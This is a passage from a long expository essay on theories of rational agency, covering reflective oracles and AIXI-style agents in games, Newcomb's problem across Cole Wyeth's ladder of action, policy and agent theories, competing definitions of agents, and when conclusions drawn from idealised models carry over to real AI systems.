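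Suppose B likes chips twice as much as coke and doesn't mind what she gives up when she loses. Heads and tails are equally good for her only if the chance that A shows heads is exactly 2/3. If she puts it at 0.66, heads is worth 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 to her and tails is worth 0.66, so she will certainly show heads.

On any given day, the probability of an exact tie is zero. A tie would require B's tastes to fit her prediction exactly. Her tastes could be any real numbers within some range, but there are only finitely many histories on which she could have based that prediction.

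In the general version, each player's payoffs include small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Everyone knows the distribution, but players know only their own amounts. In some games of this kind, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other, whatever beliefs and learning methods they use and however far ahead they look. Foster and Young conclude that, a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from its actual probability.

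This result limits what the players can predict, but an observer may be able to predict more. In a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best response. In matching pennies, the long-run frequency of heads then approaches its equilibrium value. An economist could therefore have a correct theory of the players' average behaviour even though the players never learn to predict each other's next move.

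### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Reflective oracles let programs make consistent predictions about each other. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. The programs can toss coins, so the same program may output 1 on some runs and 0 on others.

A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given threshold p.

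- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Some programs may run forever without any output, and the oracle can then assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 as it likes.

The program in the question may itself consult the oracle, so we can write a contrarian program. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answered yes 30 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the rules would then require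 the oracle to answer yes every time, not 30 per cent of the time.

Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle has to answer yes to this question half the time, because no other answer is consistent. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

A program can also use the oracle to find another program's probability without running it. If the answer is yes at a threshold of 0.5 and no at 0.75, the probability is between them, and asking about 0.625 halves that range. Two players can therefore predict each other without an endless chain of simulations.

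It isn't obvious that one oracle can answer every question consistently. An oracle can be described by a table that gives the chance of a yes for every possible question. The table fixes the behaviour of every program that consults it, and the rules then determine which entries should be 1 and which should be 0. A reflective oracle is a table that already meets these requirements. Roughly, one exists for the same reason that the newspaper has a correct forecast. The required answer jumps from no to yes at the threshold, but the rules allow any odds there, which fills the gap as the contrarian's coin did.

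The original proof, from 2015, didn't show how to find such a table, but Leike and colleagues described a search that approaches one. At stage k, a computer considers only the first k questions in a list of all possible questions, uses odds that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each program for at most k steps, so it can check in finite time whether a partial table breaks the rules. If a table passes, the computer tries to extend it to the next stage. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

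Rounding a true reflective oracle gives a partial table that passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to that stage only finitely often. The tables converge on a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable, although nobody can generally tell when the search has settled.

### Agents that reason about their equals

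None of AIXI's computable hypotheses can contain another AIXI. Leike and colleagues replaced them with all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can produce. An agent might be expected to need still more computing power to find the best action under these hypotheses, in which case they could not contain that agent either.

The agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose it can go left or right, and each action has a value between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + value of left − value of right) / 2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. If left is worth 0.7 and right is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good. Without the oracle, a program that compared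 increasingly accurate estimates of two equal values might never finish.

The agent is a program with a reflective oracle, and the worlds it considers can include other agents like it. The class of such programs is closed, unlike the class of policies for the prisoner's dilemma, although it contains every computable policy, including tit-for-tat.

If two such agents play matching pennies and know each other's policies, the oracle's random answers make each show heads half the time. With any other odds, one of them would have a definite best action and would always take it. Leike and colleagues proved that these agents have a Nash equilibrium in every computable game.

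Agents that don't know the game can still fail to reach an equilibrium, even when each considers the other's policy possible. Suppose A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while B always shows heads. A wins two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Both could easily do better, but with the dogmatic priors described earlier, each believes that any change will end all future rewards, so neither ever changes. Leike and colleagues showed that agents who use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this problem. Over time, the probability that such an agent is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

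*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended this work. It proved that ordinary Bayesian players with a shared reflective oracle come close to a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and repeat it forever. The 2016 paper suggested this without a full proof, and wrongly claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

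For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues showed that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if the prior's weights add up to 1 and a computer can approximate them to any chosen accuracy. Simplicity-based priors often don't meet this condition, because their weights add up to less than 1 and the agent might fail to pick a hypothesis. When a prior does meet it, the agents don't need to know at first that other players exist. The strategies are limit-computable for a suitable choice of oracle, so a computer can approximate them.

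Wyeth and colleagues also considered an agent that chooses its next action by predicting its later actions instead of planning them. The agent's own policy has to be among those it considers possible. They showed that a reflective oracle makes this possible too.

These results don't contradict Foster and Young's, because the players are different. Here, there are only as many payoffs as programs to describe them, so payoffs can't vary over all the real numbers. The oracle also affects the players' exact beliefs, because it assigns the missing probability of programs that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this lets it make two actions exactly equal in value, which almost never happens in Foster and Young's games.

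### What the oracle costs

With reflective oracles, an agent in the class can learn the theory, predict what the other members will do and choose its best response, and it will still be a member. So Wyeth's worry that the theory must keep being extended to include agents' discoveries doesn't apply to what they discover about each other, as long as they all belong to the class.

These agents have very little else to discover, though, because like AIXI they start with every hypothesis they will ever need and have no use for methods that save time or memory. A person who finds a faster way to predict her rivals gains an advantage that these agents could not, and a theory of bounded agents would have to account for that advantage.

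Real agents also can't consult the oracle. They could run the search for a while and use its current answers, but two agents who stopped at different times might have different answers and mispredict each other. Proofs about what happens in the limit don't establish how long the agents would have to search before such mistakes became rare.

Even with unlimited computation, the agents have to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. *Modeling versus Implementation* mentions that it might also be reasonable for a single agent reasoning about itself over time, provided that its intelligence doesn't increase radically.

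The choice of oracle can also affect what the agents do. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, and a shared oracle can determine which one they follow, much as a forecast that people believe can determine whether there is a bank run. An observer who knows only that the drivers are rational and share an oracle can't tell which side they will choose.

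The oracle is therefore another input to the theory, like an agent's utilities and prior, and leaving it unspecified makes the theory much less informative. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle makes it computable, so saying that an agent's behaviour is computable with some reflective oracle rules out no behaviour. They also prove that every distribution an ordinary computer can approximate to any chosen accuracy is computable with every reflective oracle, but they don't know whether any other distributions are.

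## Different theories for different questions

Even if there is no single theory of agency, there may be good theories of parts of it. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth suggests that different aspects of agency may need different paradigms, though he expects some general principles to apply and some connections between the paradigms. Elsewhere he makes this pluralism more specific by arranging theories of rationality on a ladder, with the most simplified at the top.

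### Three rungs

Suppose kidnappers have taken a hostage, and a government has to decide whether to pay. An action theory is about which act is best, and paying may well be the best act. A policy theory is about which rule is best when others can learn the rule. Kidnappers who know that the government never pays may not take hostages, so never paying could be the best rule even if paying is the best act once they have a hostage. An agent theory is about which physical system is best to build. Someone designing a ministry to deal with kidnappings would also have to think about its speed, its running costs and how badly its officials decide when tired.

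| Rung | What the theorist chooses | What can affect the world | Examples | General solution, in Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | An act | The act alone | Causal decision theory; reinforcement learning | Arguably AIXI |
| Policy theory | A rule for acting | The acts, and whatever the world can learn about the rule | Functional decision theory; some forms of evidential decision theory | None yet |
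| Agent theory | A physical system | Everything about the system | Theories of embedded agents; bounded optimality | None, "not in the least" |

In bounded optimality, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach, the designer looks for the best program to run on a particular machine. The decision theories in the table disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

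### Newcomb's problem on each rung

You are in a room with two boxes. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

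Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the action, as *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) explains. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works out the figures:

- Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So they take one box. The same reasoning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

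Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. If the closed box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × q. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so causal decision theorists take both.

The arithmetic is right in each case, but causal theorists use the same q for both actions. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* attributes this to their causal map, which leaves out their own decision procedure. They therefore treat the choice as independent of the disposition that the predictor studied. This simplification defines the top rung, where the theorist treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the world.

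If you could choose a rule before the predictor studied you, your rule would be one of the causes of her forecast. Even a causal theorist would then choose the rule of taking one box, because its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. The theorist can consistently want to be a person who takes one box and still think, once the boxes are in front of her, that taking both is the better act. A pluralist can say that both judgments are correct because they answer different questions.

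This doesn't settle what a good policy theory would be. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares Newcomb's problem with an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Evidential theorists don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't protect them. The paper concludes that the most successful agent would smoke and also take one box, but neither evidential nor causal reasoning recommends both. Functional decision theorists try to get both answers by choosing as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever it occurs. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on that output, but whether someone has the lesion does not.

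On the bottom rung, the answer depends on what the predictor reads. Suppose she makes her forecast by running an exact simulation of you, and you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the real closed box to be full. If you care about how much the real you receives, taking one box has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so a causal theorist would take one box too. Wyeth says he would take one box for this reason, and would take both if he knew he wasn't in a simulation.

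A predictor who examines neurons or circuits directly may not run a simulation. Two robots could follow the same rule with different circuits, and a predictor who had learned to read one might misjudge the other. Wyeth thinks a designer should build an agent to take one box if such predictors are common. But without experience of a particular predictor, nobody can tell which arrangement of circuits she would reward.

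Some philosophers doubt that anyone faces this problem in real life. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life examples, rejected them all, and challenged his opponents to describe one fully. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed analysis of how a predictor could become accurate, and argues that a person could plausibly face such a choice. If Bermúdez is right, causal theorists will seldom lose money by ignoring their own predictability.

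### Generality and usefulness

Wyeth claims that the more simplified rungs have produced more elegant theory and more practical results. Action theory is used throughout economics, finance and AI. He knows of no useful industrial application of policy theory, and he says the general theories of embedded agents don't seem to have inspired any algorithms. He is fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct where it applies. But he thinks that unless the agents are simple programs that others can copy exactly, it outperforms causal decision theory in very few cases.

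The ransom example seems to count against him, because people often choose rules knowing that others will read them. Governments announce that they won't pay ransoms, and shops promise to match their rivals' prices. But an economist can analyse these cases with action theory by treating the announcement as an act. This works whenever an agent can choose its rule before others read it. Policy theory is needed only when others read the rule first, as in Newcomb's problem, and people meet such cases much less often.

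The historical record is also an uneven comparison, because action theory dates from the eighteenth century and policy theory only from the late twentieth. Engineers have also mostly used action theory where the agent is nearly separate from its environment. For example, a Go program's opponent sees its moves but not its code. The lack of applications for the lower rungs is therefore weak evidence about their value for agents whose code others can inspect.

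Wyeth's judgement that Markov decision processes have been more useful than AIXI concerns a different kind of simplification. Suppose a game has four possible observations and two possible actions at each step. After ten steps there are 8¹⁰ possible histories, more than a billion, and AIXI may need a different plan for each. A Markov decision process assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so if the game has 100 states, a programmer can store the value of each action in each state in a table with 200 entries.

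Both models belong on the top rung of the ladder, since in neither model does the world have access to the agent's rule. The simplification comes from an assumption about the world. As Abram Demski pointed out to Wyeth, the ladder describes only one way to simplify a theory.

A convenient assumption helps only if it is also nearly true. Algorithms for Markov decision processes sometimes work well enough even in robotics, where the Markov assumption is slightly false. In a game where a player must remember a password from the first room, the table of 200 entries would be useless unless the programmer added the password to the state. Wyeth doesn't expect Markov assumptions to lead to general intelligence, and he allows that AIXI may become more useful as AI systems become more general.

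### Several true theories, or one unsolved theory

Wyeth's explanation of his ladder suggests that there is one true theory of agency, although the ladder can at first seem to support several. He says that agent theory, which he calls more fundamental, should settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, and he treats the higher rungs as simplifications of agent theory.

Each theory is also an approximation that agrees with the more general one below it wherever its extra assumption holds, much as Newton's formula for momentum agrees with Einstein's at low speeds. If nothing in the world can read an agent's rule, the best rule is the one that picks the best act each time. If only a system's behaviour matters, any system that follows the best rule is best. For example, it is right to take both boxes when the predictor made its prediction by tossing a coin, and the more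 general theories don't contradict this.

The bottom rung is so far only a question. Wyeth doubts that it has a general answer, because the best thing to build depends on the details of the universe. It might not even be intelligent. If a flood is coming, he remarks, it may be a boat. "Build whatever would have the best results" is true everywhere, but it is as uninformative as "every agent follows its policy".

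People also need theories for different purposes. A person might have to rewire her brain to match the best design for an agent. She can't do that, so she needs advice about acts and habits. An engineer designing a new machine has more freedom. These differences make pluralism about advice reasonable, but it is compatible with a single underlying theory that each user applies to what she can change. I think the ladder shows that several theories are useful, but it gives little reason to think that several incompatible ones are true.

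### Agents and devices

Pluralism would go deeper if two observers could disagree about whether something is an agent and both be right. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses the term "the intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adopts a common reading of this view, that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and we can only find out how well it fits that description.

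Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer watches what a system does and considers two kinds of explanation. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives the two kinds equal probability at the start, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

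Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the devices.

They tested the method on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by over 900 to one. A clumsy 66-step route to a balloon only 36 steps away favoured an agent more strongly, by about 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

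In the most revealing case, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. If the observer allowed for changes of goal, the odds were hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent. If not, the same movements were about a trillion times more probable under the device explanation. The results differed only because the observer considered different explanations.

A thermostat is near the borderline on this definition. We can describe it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the descriptions are about equally simple. Suppose they predict its behaviour equally well, and the observer halves a description's prior weight for each extra bit. If the goal takes three more bits to write than the rule, the odds are eight to one in favour of the device description. In another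 language the goal might be shorter than the rule, and the odds would favour the agent description.

### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly placed to stop the water, but it isn't trying to. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't move if the pipe were wider.

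Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left if it is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would behave the same as the agent before the change, but it would keep going right afterwards and so would not count as an agent.

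To test a thermostat in this way, we could rewire the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would switch it on when the room was cold, and leave it on as the room got colder, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy generally isn't an agent if it can no longer change, but the training process is.

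So a thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, while for Kenton and colleagues it is either clearly not an agent or part of one, depending on where we draw the boundary. The result of the causal test also depends on which variables the observer chooses to measure. If a scientist records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the test will lead her to conclude that the mouse values being in the right-hand square.

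These results still leave factual reasons to choose one definition over another. Any observer can see the difference between the clockwork mouse and the real one by moving the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' test is better for finding out how a system will respond to change, provided that the researcher can run the experiment. Orseau and colleagues' method needs only a record of past behaviour.

### Frames and compression

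In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency needs a reference frame. They start from a standard account with four conditions, and for each condition they identify a choice the observer has to make.

- **A boundary.** A person with a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** The answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
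- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A rock can have the goal of rolling downhill.
- **Adaptation.** A thermostat adapts if any change in output counts, but not if we say that it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical, and that they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim. They make a good case that an observer has to specify something before asking whether a system is an agent, but a weaker case that the choices are, as they call them, arbitrary. "The broken thermostat wants 20°" adds nothing to "its output is stuck at 20°", and they accept that usefulness in prediction might be a principle for choosing frames.

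Frame-dependence wouldn't rule out a universal theory either. If you walk forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, your speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Physicists can use one theory for both frames because they have a rule for converting between them. A theory of agency could take the frame as another input, alongside an agent's utilities and prior, if someone found rules for converting descriptions of agents from one frame to another. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) leaves less to the observer and calls for a theory that covers every level of agency.

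Hallgren treats talk of agents as a way of compressing behaviour and gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. If a researcher cuts that path, the mould finds the next best one. A control theorist describes the mould as a network of tubes, each correcting its distance from a set point, while a developmental biologist describes it as parts that pursue local goals and coordinate with one another. Many cognitive scientists would deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal.

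Hallgren argues that none of these frameworks is simply wrong, because each makes predictions that hold in some contexts. But he also says that their predictions differ. The control theorist expects no learning from one trial to the next, while the biologist expects the mould to adapt to new challenges in ways that simple feedback wouldn't produce. When their predictions about the same mould in the same maze conflict, at most one can be right, and an experiment can decide between them. The descriptions are different ways of saying the same thing only where their predictions agree, so part of the variety Hallgren documents is ordinary scientific disagreement.

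### Boundaries in the world

In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, one commenter claimed that the separation between an agent and its surroundings comes from how we frame our observations. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, there would be no differences between any things at all. The bonds that hold a chair together are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and far more information flows within each person's brain than between two people exchanging comments. Any sufficiently detailed description has to include these differences, whatever concepts we use.

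The first commenter answered that we know about the gaps only through our models of the world, so we can't claim they exist independently of all modelling. That may be so, but it applies equally to electrons and mountains, and gives no reason to think that agents depend on observers more than anything else does. The objection is also limited, because a strong gap shows where a chair ends too, and a chair isn't an agent, so finding a boundary doesn't settle whether the thing inside it has goals.

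Some philosophers and biologists would say that the system also determines its own goals. *Transforming Agency* (2024) uses an account in which an agent has to produce its own individuality, and in doing so defines norms of viability, the conditions it must meet to go on existing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies this definition, because it would starve if it swam the wrong way for long enough, whatever goal an observer assigned to it. By contrast, a thermostat that sticks at 20° fails only by its users' standards.

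This is a good reply to the claim that all goals depend on the observer, but it makes agency much narrower. A chess program doesn't maintain itself, yet we can still predict its victories by treating winning as its goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) suggests a way to include such cases by studying systems that behave as if they were agents, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), casts doubt on whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

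Wyeth regards agents as an empirical cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. When a commenter asked about a thermostat, he called it "a very weak agent, or not an agent". He would rather discuss the properties of particular algorithms than classify borderline cases. That is sensible when someone wants to rely on a model, because people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can still agree on what it will do if the heater starts to cool the room.

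## How a conclusion passes from an ideal model to a real system

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) defines an idealisation as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the system we care about. His example is a clay brick that stands in for a wooden block. We can use the brick to learn how blocks stack, but not whether they float. An approximation, in his terms, is an inexact description and doesn't involve a second system.

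A stone that has fallen through thin air for t seconds has a speed of roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. We can turn this approximation into an idealisation by imagining another stone, falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt. Physicists know when they can rely on the imaginary stone because they also have an equation that includes the air. If the friction coefficient is 0.01 per second, the vacuum speed is half a per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after a hundred. Nobody has such an equation for the difference between AIXI and a real agent, so people who reason from AIXI need another reason to expect the two to agree.

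### When a limit misleads

One possible reason to apply conclusions about AIXI to real agents is that agents become more like AIXI as they become more capable, just as a stone's fall becomes more like a fall in a vacuum as the air gets thinner. Norton shows that arguments of this kind can fail even in elementary geometry.

A capsule of radius 1 is a cylinder with half a sphere on each end. As the cylinder gets longer, the ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

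If we instead stretch the sphere in one direction, it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid. In the limit this also becomes an infinite cylinder of radius 1, but its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, while the cylinder's is 2. The ratios differ because stretching spreads the ellipsoid's taper over a greater length without removing it. The average radius stays at π/4 and the average squared radius at 2/3, whereas both are 1 for a cylinder. Per unit of length, a long ellipsoid has an average surface area of about 2π times the average radius and an average volume of π times the average squared radius, which gives a ratio of 3π/4.

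Sometimes there is no limiting system. A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows, but there is no infinitely large sphere to have a ratio of zero. In physics, the infinite system may exist mathematically but behave absurdly. Norton describes an infinite chain of masses and springs that can start moving spontaneously, violating conservation of energy, even though every finite chain conserves it.

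The infinite cylinder is still a good model of part of the ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gets longer, any stretch of fixed length around its middle gets arbitrarily close to a cylinder. The model is therefore reliable for questions about that stretch, but may not be for questions about the whole ellipsoid.

Given a fixed history and enough time, a computer can settle on AIXI's next action, unless two or more actions tie for best. But a real agent has a roughly fixed amount of computation and a history that keeps growing. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argued that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal predictor in the long run.

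An agent can also score almost as high as AIXI without acting like it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives an environment with a complexity of 30 bits a weight of less than a billionth. If it takes at least 30 bits to describe our world, an agent could come within a billionth of AIXI's score and still fail completely in our world.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to start in July 2026, bases its work on the belief that reinforcement learning agents converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, provided that they keep learning and pursue long-term goals. It acknowledges that this claim needs more rigour and that it doesn't know how close the agents will get or by what route. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the claim could mean either that theorists can define some sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI,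 or that the systems companies actually build will form such a sequence. The commenter thought the first was probably true but saw little reason to believe the second, because developers use reward to bring about the behaviour they want and will tend to keep the training methods for which this works.

Even if real agents converge to AIXI, only some conclusions about it will carry over. In the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth says statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that are robust to constant factors. For example, a guarantee that an agent will eventually stop making a certain mistake still holds if the agent first makes a hundred times as many of them as expected, but a guarantee that it will make the mistake at most once does not. Wyeth thinks constant factors would probably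 spoil an attempt to give an AI system exactly the right values, which is one reason he thinks more about how to control such systems.

### The second best

Moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this result in 1956, called the theory of the second best. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others is generally no longer best.

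Suppose a chemical costs $2 a unit to make, and each unit also does $4 of damage to a river. The maker doesn't pay for the damage. Q units sell for 10 − Q dollars each. A monopolist earns the most by selling 4 units at $6. The total benefit to society, after subtracting the costs of production and pollution, is then $8, the highest possible. Competing firms would drive the price down to $2 and sell 8 units, and the total benefit would be zero. Competition is one of the conditions for an ideal market, but here it lowers the total benefit because firms still don't pay for the pollution.

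Agents can also have flaws that cancel out. Suppose a traveller underestimates every journey by fifteen minutes, but is so anxious that she leaves fifteen minutes before she thinks she needs to. If she stops being anxious and leaves exactly when she thinks she needs to, she becomes more like an expected utility maximiser and starts missing trains. Similarly, AIXI never discovers that the dogmatic prior described earlier is wrong, but an agent with the same prior would discover this if it occasionally pressed the other button by accident.

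The philosopher Julia Staffel has studied when people benefit from being closer to perfect rationality, even though they can't reach it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance to no rain. The two should add up to 100 per cent. We can measure her inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) and adding the squares. Her inaccuracy is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she lowers both probabilities to 50 per cent, her inaccuracy falls to 0.50 in either case. If she lowers only the chance of rain, to 40 per cent, her probabilities again add up correctly, but her inaccuracy rises to 0.72 if it rains.

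Staffel thinks approximating the ideal is worthwhile if you do it in the right way, so the theory of the second best doesn't prove that ideals are useless as guides. But a system that is more rational than the last one won't necessarily behave more like an ideally rational agent in the respect that matters. Anyone who concludes that it will has to say which of its remaining flaws might have been compensating for one another.

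### Small worlds

The distinction between small and large worlds goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations in 1954. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has one egg left, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. Savage lists the result of each action if the egg is good and if it is rotten. The cook can then use his probabilities and preferences to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

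The table leaves almost everything out. If a guest is allergic to eggs, the best action may be to make soup, but soup isn't in the table. Savage knew this and thought it would be ridiculous to apply his theory to a person's whole life at once, but he couldn't say exactly how to choose a small world that would give the same advice as a complete description.

Meaningness' *Acting on the truth*, a chapter of an online book about the limits of formal rationality, similarly argues that a theory can guarantee that an action is the best one only relative to a closed list of possibilities, and that the guarantee fails whenever an unlisted factor interferes. Such theories can still be useful, because people can sometimes change the world to fit the list. For example, aircraft manufacturers can rely on detailed production plans because they use reliable parts and shield the work from outside disturbances.

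AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so its own world isn't small in this sense. But a theorist who uses AIXI as a model has chosen a small world, in which the agent has a fixed set of actions, a protected memory and no body. Wyeth recognises the general problem in *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), where he says that the truth may be too complex to hold in mind, so that any hypothesis we can consider is incomplete.

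### Three standards for a useful theory

Wyeth has proposed three standards for judging whether an elegant theory of intelligence is likely to be useful.

The first is that the theory shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices in its definitions. Wyeth's example is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It can compute the same functions whether the tape extends in one direction or both, and however many symbols it uses (provided there are at least two). The lambda calculus, a system for rewriting formulas that has no tape, can also compute the same functions. Wyeth also wants the theory to stay approximately right when its assumptions are only approximately true. He thinks linear algebra is so useful because most things people want to optimise are smooth, so they are approximately linear over short distances.

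The second standard is that an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Wyeth's example is Bayesian probability theory, because Bayesians with different priors tend to come to agree. A general method usually does worse at a given job than one designed for it, so it needs to adapt quickly to its circumstances.

Finally, the theory should have a continuous version. Suppose a machine has thirty on/off switches, and we want the combination that makes it run fastest. There are about a billion combinations, and testing one may tell us little about the rest. If we can replace the switches with dials, we can turn each one slightly, see whether the machine speeds up, and keep going in the direction that helps. Deep learning, Wyeth's example, adjusts the numbers in a neural network in roughly this way. He isn't sure why continuous optimisation works so much better in practice.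 He considers this standard more controversial than the others and basically subordinate to them.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction does well. Wyeth regards the training of today's language models as a continuous version of the problem that Solomonoff's theory solves. AIXI does somewhat worse because the choice of universal machine matters more. Theories of the best physically embedded agent do worst. The best agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, would probably look nothing like the best agent in our universe.

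These standards were meant to identify theories that are useful for building or understanding AI, and only the first helps much in judging whether a conclusion is reliable. A method that is easy to train may still be a bad model of the systems we care about. A conclusion can also be robust even if the theory as a whole isn't. Which button AIXI presses may depend on its prior, but under any prior, it won't give up reward for information that couldn't affect what it does or gets later. So it is better to apply the first standard to each conclusion separately, by changing the theory's arbitrary choices and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

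### From model to code

A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation* arranged the possible relations between a theory and a working AI system on a scale. The commenter is probably Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents and had used the same central example in 2020.

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in the AI system, and a computer may even check the proofs against its code.
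2. They prove theorems, or at least make conjectures, about an algorithm that would be feasible in principle but is too slow to compete. The real code is very similar, and there are good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
3. The ideal algorithm inspired the real one, but rules of thumb do much of the work. Deep Q-learning is related to Q-learning in this way.
4. The ideal is something like AIXI, which nobody could run and which has little direct resemblance to the real algorithm. There is still some reason to expect real systems to have similar properties.

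Q-learning keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and corrects the entries as rewards arrive. Mathematicians have proved that the entries converge to the right values under suitable conditions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states, but Kosoy said in 2020 that she knew of no such guarantee for it.

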